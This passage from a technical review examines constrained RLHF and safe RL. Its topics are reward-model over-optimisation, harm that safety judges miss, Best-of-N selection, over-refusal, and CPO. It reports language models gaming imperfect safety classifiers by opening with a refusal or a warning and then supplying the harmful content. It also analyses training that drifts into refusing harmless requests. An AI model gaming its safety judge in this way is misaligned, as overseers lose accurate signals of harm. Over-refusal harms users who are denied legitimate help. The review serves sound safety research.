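The stricter constraints have the same weakness. RePO penalises each response that scores above zero, so it does not penalise a harmful response that the cost model misses and scores at −2. The high-confidence test from Chittepu and colleagues bounds the average score given by the cost model they trained. Testing more responses would give a more precise estimate of that average, but it would not reveal the bias in the scores.

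### What happened to reward models

Researchers have studied this problem mostly with rewards, where they call it over-optimisation. Past some point, a higher score from the learned model comes with worse results. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human ratings by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the results, and then trained a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

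If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score during reinforcement learning roughly followed

d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). By this formula, a policy whose KL divergence is about 7.4 times (e²) its value at the peak has lost everything it gained.

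Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues also point out that simple independent noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the true scores and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would rise with the proxy's, only more slowly. Some errors must therefore be larger or more systematic than such noise.

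*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes over-optimisation to uncertainty in the reward model and to the shift in the responses it scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train without a separate reward model, so C-DPO and PD-DPO could have the problem too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study gave no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data, so developers can't use that study to calculate how many labels they need.

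A cost limit removes some of the pressure to optimise against the cost model, because λ falls once the measured cost is below its limit, whereas reward maximisation never stops pushing the reward up. But the reward still pushes the policy towards helpful answers whose harm the cost model misses, as in the three-response example.

### Measurements of missed harm during training

Few studies directly compare a training signal for harm with independent ratings of harm during training. Dai and colleagues had people judge the models after training. Beaver-v3's responses rarely contained harm of any kind, so the 29% in the invented example shouldn't be read as a forecast.

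The closest measurement comes from Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, using Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus this probability. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, also judged the responses, but their judgements did not affect the reward. In some Llama runs, they rounded Jev's probability to a yes-or-no verdict, and in others they replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier.

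The table gives percentages of responses to harmful prompts in the Llama runs, for the first 50 training steps and for steps 150 to 299. "Passed" harm is harm that an outside judge detected but the training judge classified as safe with high confidence.

| Training signal and run | All harm, by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, run 1 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.44 |
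| Jev's probability, run 2 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Jev's yes or no, run 1 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 1.42 → 1.98 |
| Jev's yes or no, run 2 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.49 → 2.16 |
| WildGuard's probability, run 1 | 8.8 → 0.4 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 |
| WildGuard's probability, run 2 | 10.1 → 0.6 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 |

With Jev's probability as the reward, passed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs. Detected harm usually fell faster, so passed harm made up a larger share of the remaining harm. In the second run in the table, that share rose from 13% to 32%. This resembles the noisy case in the covariance formula, where the constraint helps, but less than we would expect from the score.

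When the cost model gave yes-or-no verdicts, the amount of harmful output it passed as safe rose during training. The language model still did better on HarmBench than before training, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

In the WildGuard runs, the measured harm depended heavily on the outside judge. Qwen3Guard detected almost no harm by the end, while passed harm as judged by gpt-oss doubled in one run. Most of the responses behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of 310 such responses as unsafe.

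Two human annotators labelled 200 responses from the end of two runs that used Jev's probability. Of the responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13% had a final human label of "harmful". Lee and colleagues estimate that the outside judges overstated the harm that Jev passed seven- to ninefold. But the annotators often disagreed (Cohen's κ was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so it was uncertain which responses near the boundary were truly harmful.

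This experiment is also an easier test than the three-response example. Harmful prompts carried no reward for helpfulness, so a refusal could score as well as any other response, and there was no multiplier. The falls in passed harm don't show what would happen if a reward model favoured harmful answers.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested optimisation against a learned safety classifier by choosing among finished responses instead of training. They sampled up to 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts, discarded those that the classifier, Llama Guard 3, rejected, and returned the one with the highest reward. They then evaluated the returned response with HarmBench's classifier.

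With the Beaver reward model from Safe RLHF, the harmful share rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%. The candidates and the safety filter were the same, so the ranking caused the difference. In 1.6% of cases, only harmful responses had passed the filter. In the rest, a safe response had also passed, but a harmful one had a higher reward.

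Wachi and colleagues prove that even a very small error rate can lead to a harmful output. If a harmful response passes the filter, outscores every safe one and has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, the highest-scoring of 100 samples will be harmful 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 500 will be harmful 99% of the time.

There is also evidence that training on a guard model's verdicts produces real improvements. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3Guard as judge improved 8 of 11 measures as scored by WildGuard. The method also made attacks succeed less often according to the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o. This fits the results with Jev, since harm can fall according to every judge while the training judge misses a larger share of what remains.

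### Cost models that react to keywords

A cost model can also score safe responses as unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" more than to what a response means. In one of the paper's examples, a would-be hacker asks how to get information out of government databases. The response is a refusal that also calls social engineering dangerous and unethical, and the cost model scores it as unsafe.

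Experts judged a Safe RLHF model's responses to 1,000 prompts. The same responses were scored with Safe RLHF's cost model and with the paper's own, which was trained on 2,500 examples labelled safe or unsafe.

| Cost model | Responses it called safe | Experts agreed | Experts called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF*'s | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The old cost model flagged more than 600 responses that the experts considered safe. The new one flagged far fewer of them, but with both models, about 9% of the responses that passed were harmful.

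The gap between the old model's results here and the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured is probably too large for keywords alone to explain. The prompts were also different, and the new labels counted any content with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent.

A model that relies on keywords should also miss harm that avoids them, as the paper claims, but these counts are mostly evidence of false alarms. The paper gives one suggestive example from a Safe RLHF model. When asked how to launder money through a business, the model warned that this was illegal and not recommended, then began to explain how to do it. gpt-oss detected the same pattern in the WildGuard runs. If warnings lower the measured cost, training can teach the model to add a warning and keep the harmful content.

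*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats short, formulaic refusals of reasonable requests as another way to exploit a safety reward. Its judge, like the outside judges for Jev, is not used in training.

### Constraints as a remedy for over-optimisation

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used the Lagrange multiplier to prevent over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using two rewards. One was METEOR, a formula that compares the line's words and phrasing with a reference answer. The other came from an intent classifier, which checks whether the line has the right purpose, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human evaluation.

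When the model was trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The paper calls the value of each reward at that peak its proxy point. The paper's most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward at its proxy point. The multipliers that weighted the rewards could become negative, so training pushed a reward back down if it rose above its proxy point.

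This method had the best evaluation scores and stayed more stable than ordinary PPO when training ran three times as long. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the results worse. The right thresholds for the two rewards together differed from those for each reward alone, because the rewards were correlated.

A multiplier can hold a score at a chosen value, but finding the proxy point, the value at which the score stops being trustworthy, requires access to the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues found the proxy points from several training runs, or by adjusting the thresholds during one run with regular checks against the evaluation score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a learned reward model and used a gold model to find the point.

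Capping the helpfulness reward might improve safety more than tightening the cost limit. In the three-response example at λ = 3, the average reward is 0.86. Capping it at 0.25 would keep missed harm to about 8%. Over a whole dataset, though, a cap on the average reward would also restrict useful answers to harmless questions, and people would still need to rate actual harm to choose the cap.

### New labels and several judges

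The most direct remedy is to collect new labels in each round. In the example, about 10 of 1,000 responses from the reference model are missed harms, compared with about 287 of 1,000 from the trained policy, so over-optimisation produces the examples that a new cost model needs. Dai and colleagues collected new labels each round and added prompts from red-teaming, which is probably one reason their final model did well with human judges.

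Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested relabelling over four rounds, with a gold model providing the labels instead of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even when the policy had moved far away. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained whatever the researchers changed.

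The best results came from training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original supervised model. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Safe RLHF continued from the latest model, so this result is a reason to try restarting its policy instead. However, Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million, and they added no red-teaming. New human labels also can't correct harm that the labellers overlook.

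Another remedy is to train several models and combine their scores pessimistically, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) does for rewards. For costs, this could mean taking the highest score. If three cost models each missed 1% of harmful responses independently, all three would miss only one harmful response in a million.

Real judges make many of the same mistakes. On a test set with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 also passed 15 of them, but would have passed only about 3 if the two judges' errors were independent. In a separate sample of 10 confidently passed responses that humans had labelled harmful, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught at most one. A second judge can help, but much less than it would if errors were independent.

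Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from all rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest one. Taking the lowest reward from any of the models worked better with the larger reward models, and by the fourth round it performed nearly as well as pooling all the labels. The equivalent for safety would be to treat a response as harmful if any cost model classified it as harmful, but this would also accumulate the models' false alarms.

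### Rules and the KL penalty

If a program can check a rule, no cost model is needed, but rules about the content of an answer usually require a judge. Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method, combines written rules with a language model that grades the response. The rules make the standard easier to inspect, but the grader can still be wrong.

Rules also tend to give yes-or-no verdicts, and rounding Jev's probability to yes or no increased passed harm. With yes-or-no rewards, 92% of GRPO's groups of answers to harmful prompts had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. With probabilities as rewards, the figure was 70–75%. A separate rule for each kind of harm might give a finer signal, but these experiments didn't test that.

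The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards missed harm. In the three-response example, with λ high enough to eliminate detected harm, the final share of missed harm is 8% at β = 2, 29% at β = 1 and almost 100% at β = 0.1. Safe RLHF used β = 0.1, but its reward scores have a different scale, so the last figure can't be used to predict its share of missed harm.

A policy can stay close to the reference and still do a lot of harm. The policy with 29% missed harm has a KL divergence of only 1.2 from the reference, the same value that Gao and colleagues' formula gives for choosing the best of eight samples. KL divergence doesn't distinguish harmful changes in probability from harmless ones, so a policy can stay within a small KL limit while making one harmful kind of answer more likely.

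In their reinforcement-learning experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The trained model ended up closer to the starting model, but its gold score at any given distance didn't improve. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Wachi and colleagues tested a related safeguard that limits how strongly selection can favour any response over others that pass the filter. With the Beaver reward model, this kept the share of harmful responses closer to that of a random choice. With Skywork, 8.7% of responses were harmful, compared with 6.8% when taking the response with the highest reward. Staying close to the starting distribution limits both good and bad changes, and it can't remove harm that the filter lets through.

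### Hand-written costs can be exploited too

A simulator's cost is also a proxy, so the equation for true and measured cost applies here as well. Safety Gym caps the cost at 1 per step, so a robot already inside a hazard circle can hit a vase at no extra cost, and even a high multiplier adds no penalty for hitting the vase.

A formula written by people can also be over-optimised. METEOR contains no network trained on human preferences, yet Moskovitz and colleagues found that training on it eventually made the text worse by their other measures. The difference in reliability between a control simulator and a learned cost model is therefore one of degree.

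The difference between a hand-written cost rule and a learned cost model is still large in practice. An engineer can read Safety Gym's cost rule and change the code so that simultaneous contacts add up, and the corrected rule then applies in every layout. A learned cost model has no such line of code to change, and retraining it on new labels may create new mistakes elsewhere. A language model can also vary its wording in far more ways than a robot with two motor controls can vary its route, so training can reach many more outputs that the cost model might score wrongly.

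## Excess caution in robots and in language models

A cost model that misses harm leaves a policy less safe than its scores indicate. Training can also make a policy too cautious. A robot that never moves rarely hits anything, and a language model that refuses every request gives almost no harmful answers. These trivial safe policies meet the cost limit without doing the task. Constrained training looks for the highest reward within the limit, so it should avoid them, but in practice it can end up close to them.

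### How training drifts towards doing nothing

Suppose a language model can respond to borderline questions with a careful answer, which the cost model scores at −2, or with a refusal, which it scores at −8. Both are safe. If the limit on the average cost is 0, the model can answer every question. If the limit is −3, it has to refuse at least one in six, and if the limit is −5, at least half. Similarly, a robot that risks a collision on every trip across the floor can meet a tight limit by making fewer trips.

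An overshooting multiplier can cause refusals even when the limit is loose. Suppose harmful answers earlier in training pushed λ up to 1, but the model now answers every question carefully, with an average cost of −2 against a limit of 0. If a refusal earns 2 points less reward than a careful answer but its cost is 6 points lower, the refusal still scores higher overall, because the lower cost adds 6λ, or 6 points. Answering scores higher only when λ falls below one third. With the update rule and step size from the later rounds of Safe RLHF, that would take about 25 updates if the average cost stayed at −2, and the model could learn to refuse during those updates.

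The refusal scores higher here only because the cost term still gives credit for extra safety after the limit is met. RePO removes this credit, and in Safety Gym the credit ends once the cost reaches zero.

### Robots with a cost limit of zero

Zero is the strictest limit that Safety Gym's costs allow. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue for it in *SB-TRPO* on the grounds that no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable. They trained ten existing algorithms with this limit on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five random seeds and 20 million steps per run, and compared them with their own method.

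The table gives the final return for some of these algorithms, with the average cost in brackets. The last column gives the share of Point Goal episodes with no violation. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies. CUP and FOCOPS calculate an improved policy and project it onto a usable one.

| Algorithm | Car Circle | Point Goal | Car Goal | Point Goal, no violation |
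|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.96 (0.98) | −1.5 (9.3) | −0.89 (13) | 86% |
| C-TRPO | 0.56 (3.9) | −2.5 (8.7) | −2.1 (8.5) | 88% |
| PID multiplier | 1.3 (27) | −2.3 (17) | −0.79 (23) | 81% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 (18) | 0.11 (17) | 0.29 (16) | 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 (22) | 2.8 (42) | 2.6 (54) | 47% |
| FOCOPS | 8.4 (3.9) | 6.5 (88) | 6.0 (86) | 34% |
| CUP | 9.6 (48) | 7.2 (110) | 6.1 (110) | 15% |
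| SB-TRPO | 7.5 (0.28) | 2.4 (18) | 2.1 (18) | 68% |

CPO, C-TRPO and the PID multiplier lost nearly all their reward on these tasks. On the two Goal tasks their returns were negative, while a robot that stands still would get about zero. Returns go below zero when the robot moves away from its target, and in the Car Goal videos, CPO and C-TRPO kept away from the area with the targets and hazards. CUP and FOCOPS earned much more on the Goal tasks but had costs of 86 to 110 against a limit of zero. PPO-Lagrangian was also unsafe in more than half of its Point Goal episodes.

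Even the most cautious robots had accidents. CPO had an average cost of 9.3 on Point Goal, but only 14% of its episodes had any violation, so the cost of those episodes averaged about 66. This is possibly because a cautious robot sometimes stops inside a hazard circle and incurs a cost at every step after that.

Wagner and colleagues give a simple example of how CPO becomes too cautious. A robot can enter a room or stay outside. Inside, one action earns a reward and another causes a violation, and the robot hasn't yet learned to avoid the bad one. When the policy exceeds the limit on violations, CPO ignores the reward and reduces violations as fast as it can, and the fastest way is to enter the room less often. In this example, it never makes entering more likely again. A robot that starts by entering 30% of the time can therefore never earn more than 30% of the best safe return. A language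 model could similarly learn to refuse all questions about chemistry before it learns which details to leave out.

Multiplier methods have a different problem when the cost limit is zero. The measured cost can never be below the limit, so the standard update can only raise λ or leave it unchanged. The robot may stay unsafe while λ is small, and the update can't lower λ if it becomes too large. Safe RLHF avoids this even with a limit of zero, because safe answers have negative costs and can bring the average below zero.

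SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. It had the best balance of return and safety on several tasks, but about a third of its Goal episodes still included a violation.

Wagner and colleagues also tested four of the older algorithms with a limit of 15. The next table gives the return, counting every episode with a violation as zero, and the share of violation-free episodes in brackets.

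| Algorithm and task | Limit 0 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, Car Circle | 0.96 (99%) | 8.3 (54%) |
| C-TRPO, Car Circle | 0.54 (97%) | 11 (69%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Car Circle | 11 (81%) | 6.8 (44%) |
| CPO, Point Goal | −1.3 (86%) | 0.29 (69%) |
| C-TRPO, Point Goal | −2.2 (88%) | 1.2 (66%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Point Goal | 0.09 (79%) | −0.18 (82%) |

The paper says that on easier tasks, including Car Circle, the looser limit made robots less safe without improving their rewards much. That is true of TRPO-Lagrangian, but CPO's return on Car Circle rose almost ninefold and C-TRPO's about twentyfold, even with unsafe episodes counted as zero. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 came close to SB-TRPO, which had a return of 1.6, with unsafe episodes again counted as zero, and no violations in 68% of episodes. The limit of zero was therefore a large part of why CPO and C-TRPO were so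 cautious. But on a swimming task that restricts speed, loosening the limit cut the share of CPO's episodes without a violation from 99% to 0.1%, and its return stayed near zero.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. XSTest, a common benchmark, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 similar prompts that are harmful. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* notes that XSTest may be getting too easy for current models. OR-Bench-Hard-1K is harder, with 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because widely used models often refuse them.

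*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports XSTest results for two models trained with constraints. By human judgment, a Safe RLHF model answered 221 of the 250 harmless prompts and refused 179 of the 200 harmful ones. The paper's own model answered 225 and refused 191. Both models refused about one in ten harmless requests, which is too high a rate for a good assistant but far from blanket refusal. We would need the starting model's score to know how many of those refusals came from the constrained training.

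These results are hard to reconcile with the same paper's account of Safe RLHF's cost model. The paper reports that, on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, the cost model called 422 of 466 safe answers unsafe and was 58% accurate overall. If it really penalised nine safe answers in ten, it would be surprising for a policy trained on it to answer most of XSTest's harmless prompts. Dai and colleagues reported about 86% accuracy for their later cost models. Different prompts probably don't explain this gap, so the two groups may have run the model differently or set the boundary between safe and unsafe at different scores.

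The paper's own fixed penalty could also cause too much caution. With λ between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around safety training) remained unsafe. With λ = 30, all responses were in the safe region, but fewer were helpful. In theory, the penalty switches off once the average cost is within the limit. But this cost model outputs a probability of harm, which is never exactly zero, so with a limit near zero the penalty would hardly ever switch off.

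A developer can also limit refusals directly, as Han did, but this works only if the refusal scorer is accurate on average. One scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting Han's 10% limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0, although a separate judge found the model refused only 2% of harmless requests. That unnecessary pressure probably explains why this version reduced harm so little. A scorer that overstated harm would instead push the model towards refusing.

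*Every Sample Counts* (2026) constrains each training example instead of an average. With Llama 2 7B, a single fixed penalty corrected refusals too strongly on safe prompts and too weakly on unsafe ones. The model trained with individual constraints gave harmless responses 96.6% of the time and won 45.0% of comparisons with the original model on ordinary instructions, where 50% would mean no loss. The model trained with SafeDPO scored 78.6% and 15.7% on the same measures and moved much further from the original, with a KL divergence of 2.69 against 0.15.

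Over-refusal is also common in models trained without constraints. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model answered 91.84% of harmless XSTest prompts before DPO training on safety preferences and 80.67% after. Another way of choosing the preference data made the model 100% safe, but it then answered as few as 51.82% of the harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that a model refused 53% of OR-Bench-Hard-1K's prompts before safety training, and that the training raised this by 13 percentage points. These models and prompts differ too much to show whether constrained training causes more or less over-refusal than other methods.

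### From 0 to −3 in Safe RLHF

After the first round of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues lowered the cost limit to −3, which corresponds to a 5% probability of harm by their cost model's formula. A model whose answers all scored −2, a 12% probability of harm, would have every answer classed as safe but would still exceed the new limit. The change therefore pushed the model away from borderline answers as well as harmful ones.

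The published results show no drift into useless refusals. In the second round, fewer responses had positive cost scores. In the third, with the limit still at −3, responses moved towards higher reward while most remained harmless. Dai and colleagues explain that the model was already safe enough by then, so training mostly maintained its harmlessness.

We can't attribute these changes to the tighter limit alone, because much else changed between rounds. The meaning of −3 is also uncertain, because the later rounds penalized squared scores, which made very negative scores harder to reach. A cleaner test would train copies of the same model with several different limits, keep everything else fixed, and count the harmless requests each copy refuses.

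### Where the parallel breaks down

A robot that stands still earns no reward, so its failure is obvious from the return. A language model that refuses a request can still get a moderate score from a reward model. In the work of Dai and colleagues, annotators judged helpfulness by clarity, relevance and quality, separately from safety, and a polite, well-explained refusal can do fairly well on all three. Refusing therefore reduces a language model's reward less than standing still reduces a robot's, which makes average reward a poor way to detect excessive refusal.

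A language model can already answer questions when safety training starts, so the Doggo robot's failure to learn to walk within a cost limit has no close equivalent. The KL penalty also slightly discourages a switch to constant refusal. If the reference model refuses a harmless request 1% of the time, a policy that always refuses it has a KL divergence from the reference of ln 100, or about 4.6. With Safe RLHF's KL coefficient β of 0.1, this lowers the reward by only 0.46.

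The robot also meets its targets and its hazards in the same episode, whereas a safety dataset may contain only harmful prompts. Refusing every prompt is then correct behavior in training, and the problem appears only later, when the model refuses harmless prompts too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) mixes harmless prompts into training and rewards helpfulness on them to prevent this.

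The biggest difference is that a Safety Gym robot's sensors show where the hazards are and never register harmless floor as one, while a language model has to work out whether a request is dangerous at all. When the robot is too cautious, it has failed to learn a safe route or to balance reward against cost. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites research tracing many of language models' mistakes to reacting to a word or topic instead of to harmful intent. Smoothing the multiplier can't help a model distinguish a question about killing a computer process from one about killing a person. The nearest robot equivalent is a learned constraint that forbids too much, such as the rules Baert and colleagues extracted from demonstrations.

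Reasoning before answering might help with recognition, but Kim and Kumar found that four open models seldom used it to explore risky interpretations of a prompt. When the reasoning became harmful, the final answer tended to become more harmful. They trained a model called SEAR to consider a harmful reading and then return to a safe answer, rewarding each part separately. They report that it had the best trade-off between safety and over-refusal among open models of its type and size.

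### Safe completions

Another approach is to change what counts as a good safe answer. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) sorted prompts into those to answer, those to refuse gently and those to refuse outright. But the model still has to choose its response based on the type of request, which can fail. For example, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic device when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

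Safe-completion training judges the response instead. The model can answer in full, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest an alternative. Two graders score the response from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The safety grader gives partial marks for minor violations, and the helpfulness grader gives credit for useful alternatives as well as direct answers. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour so that a response is unsafe if it would make harm materially easier. General information is often allowed under this policy.

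To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one on safe completions and one on refusals. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe and 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. In automated grading, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for clearly malicious prompts, but only slightly for benign ones. The method therefore improved responses to risky requests more than it reduced refusals of harmless ones.

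*ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a narrower change, keeping the decision to refuse but making the refusal more explanatory and constructive. This helps when a refusal is right, but OR-Bench still counts refusing a harmless request as over-refusal, even if the refusal offers an alternative.

The safe-completion reward is helpfulness h multiplied by safety s, so a bare refusal earns very little, much like a robot that stands still. The product can also be written as

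h × s = h − h(1 − s).

The product hs equals h − h(1 − s), which has the form of reward minus λ times cost, with 1 − s as the cost and the response's own helpfulness, h, in place of λ. Because helpfulness varies between responses, no fixed λ matches the product for all of them. Suppose a full answer has h = 1 and s = 0.8, and a more general answer has h = 0.7 and s = 1. The full answer has the higher product, 0.8 to 0.7, despite its minor violation. Under a Lagrangian with λ = 2, the general answer scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6.

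A constraint could still express the main idea if a developer maximised the same helpfulness score while limiting the average of 1 − s. Because 1 − s is never negative, a refusal would earn no more credit for safety than a perfectly safe answer, and the reward would still favour useful alternatives. A limit of zero would rule out even minor violations, but λ could then only rise, as it did for Wagner and colleagues' robots. With a small positive limit, which would allow a few violations, λ could also fall. Yuan and colleagues compared safe completions only with refusal training, so their results don't show whether multiplying the scores works better than a constraint with the same graders.

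## Whether violations happen during training or after release

A cost limit can apply only to the finished policy or to every policy used during training. Robotics researchers wanted the stricter version, because a factory arm that learns by trial and error could injure someone on its first day, and making the arm safe later would not undo the injury. Researchers use the term "safe exploration" for the goal of staying within limits during learning.

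Collisions in Safety Gym are simulated and do no damage, but Ray and colleagues had real-world training in mind, because people and very complex systems are hard to simulate well. Their examples of what could go wrong include damaged power grids and misleading answers about medical emergencies.

### Measuring safety over a whole training run

Safety Gym measures safe exploration by the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. If the limit is a cost of 25 per episode and episodes last 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. The cost rate counts every unsafe step, including those within the limit, because Ray and colleagues argue that equal total costs usually carry equal risk.

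The cost rate doesn't reflect when costs occurred. A robot with a cost of 100 per episode for the first quarter of its episodes and zero afterwards has the same cost rate as one with a steady cost of 25 per episode. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a stable one, and that a dangerous start can have little effect on the cost rate of a very long run.

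It also doesn't show how unsafe steps cluster. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure that does, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each training episode, EMCC divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. It takes the largest of these fractions in each batch of episodes, then averages them over the batches in each third of training. The average can also be restricted to the worst batches.

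The test is a small task in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. Episodes last up to 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. The table shows results for three algorithms on the hardest version, averaged over three seeds.

| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, last third of training | Cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
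| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.19 | 9.00 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but CPO's EMCC of 0.20 corresponds to 10 unsafe steps in a row, and WCSAC's 0.50 corresponds to 25. Eckel and colleagues therefore conclude that CPO explored more safely. However, CPO's final policy exceeded the cost limit, while WCSAC's had almost no cost. A developer who has to pay for damage during training might prefer CPO, but a buyer of the finished robot would prefer WCSAC.

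TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of the three because it had learned a path straight through the forbidden circle, which takes only about nine steps to cross. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the average cost. EMCC also counts all unsafe steps equally, so a single catastrophic one would barely raise it.

### How CPO tries to stay safe at every update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, a method designed for safe exploration. Ordinary primal–dual training is expected to produce a safe policy only once it has converged. In one experiment, a four-legged robot trained this way stayed close to its limit until it learned to run, around update 350. Its constraint cost then jumped because the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough to match the new behaviour. CPO avoids this delay by recalculating its multiplier at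 every update.

Ideally, each update would find the policy with the highest return among those that are close to the current one and within the limit. But that requires knowing the cost of policies the robot has never run. CPO estimates it from the current policy's experience, and solves

maximise E[A_R(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

Here π_k is the current policy and π the new one. A_R and A_C are an action's advantages in reward and cost, relative to the current policy's average. The expectations are taken over the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy takes in them. If the current cost is 20, the limit is 25 and γ is 0.99, the new policy's average cost advantage can be at most 0.05. The last condition is the trust region, which keeps the new policy close enough to the current one for the estimates to be reliable.

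The estimates are still wrong to some extent, because a new policy visits new states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting violation is limited:

J_C(π_(k+1)) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, ignoring its sign. This is a real guarantee, but a weak one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the settings Eckel and colleagues used, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound tells us nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. Next to a hazard, one action can easily change the expected future cost by more than that.

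Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one is. It adds a penalty for moving away from the current policy, but when γ is close to 1 the penalty is so large that the robot would learn very slowly. CPO instead takes larger steps, at the risk of violating the limit.

A neural network can't solve even the approximate problem exactly, so CPO simplifies it again. Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters, g and b the gradients of return and cost, c the current excess over the limit, and H the curvature of the KL divergence. CPO solves

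maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

When some step meets both conditions, the solution has the form

Δ = H⁻¹(g − λb)/μ,

where λ is the price of cost and μ is the multiplier that enforces the trust region. The algorithm then shortens the step if the batch suggests that the new policy would break the constraint. If no step within the trust region can reach the limit, CPO makes the cost-only update that Wagner and colleagues blame for its excessive caution.

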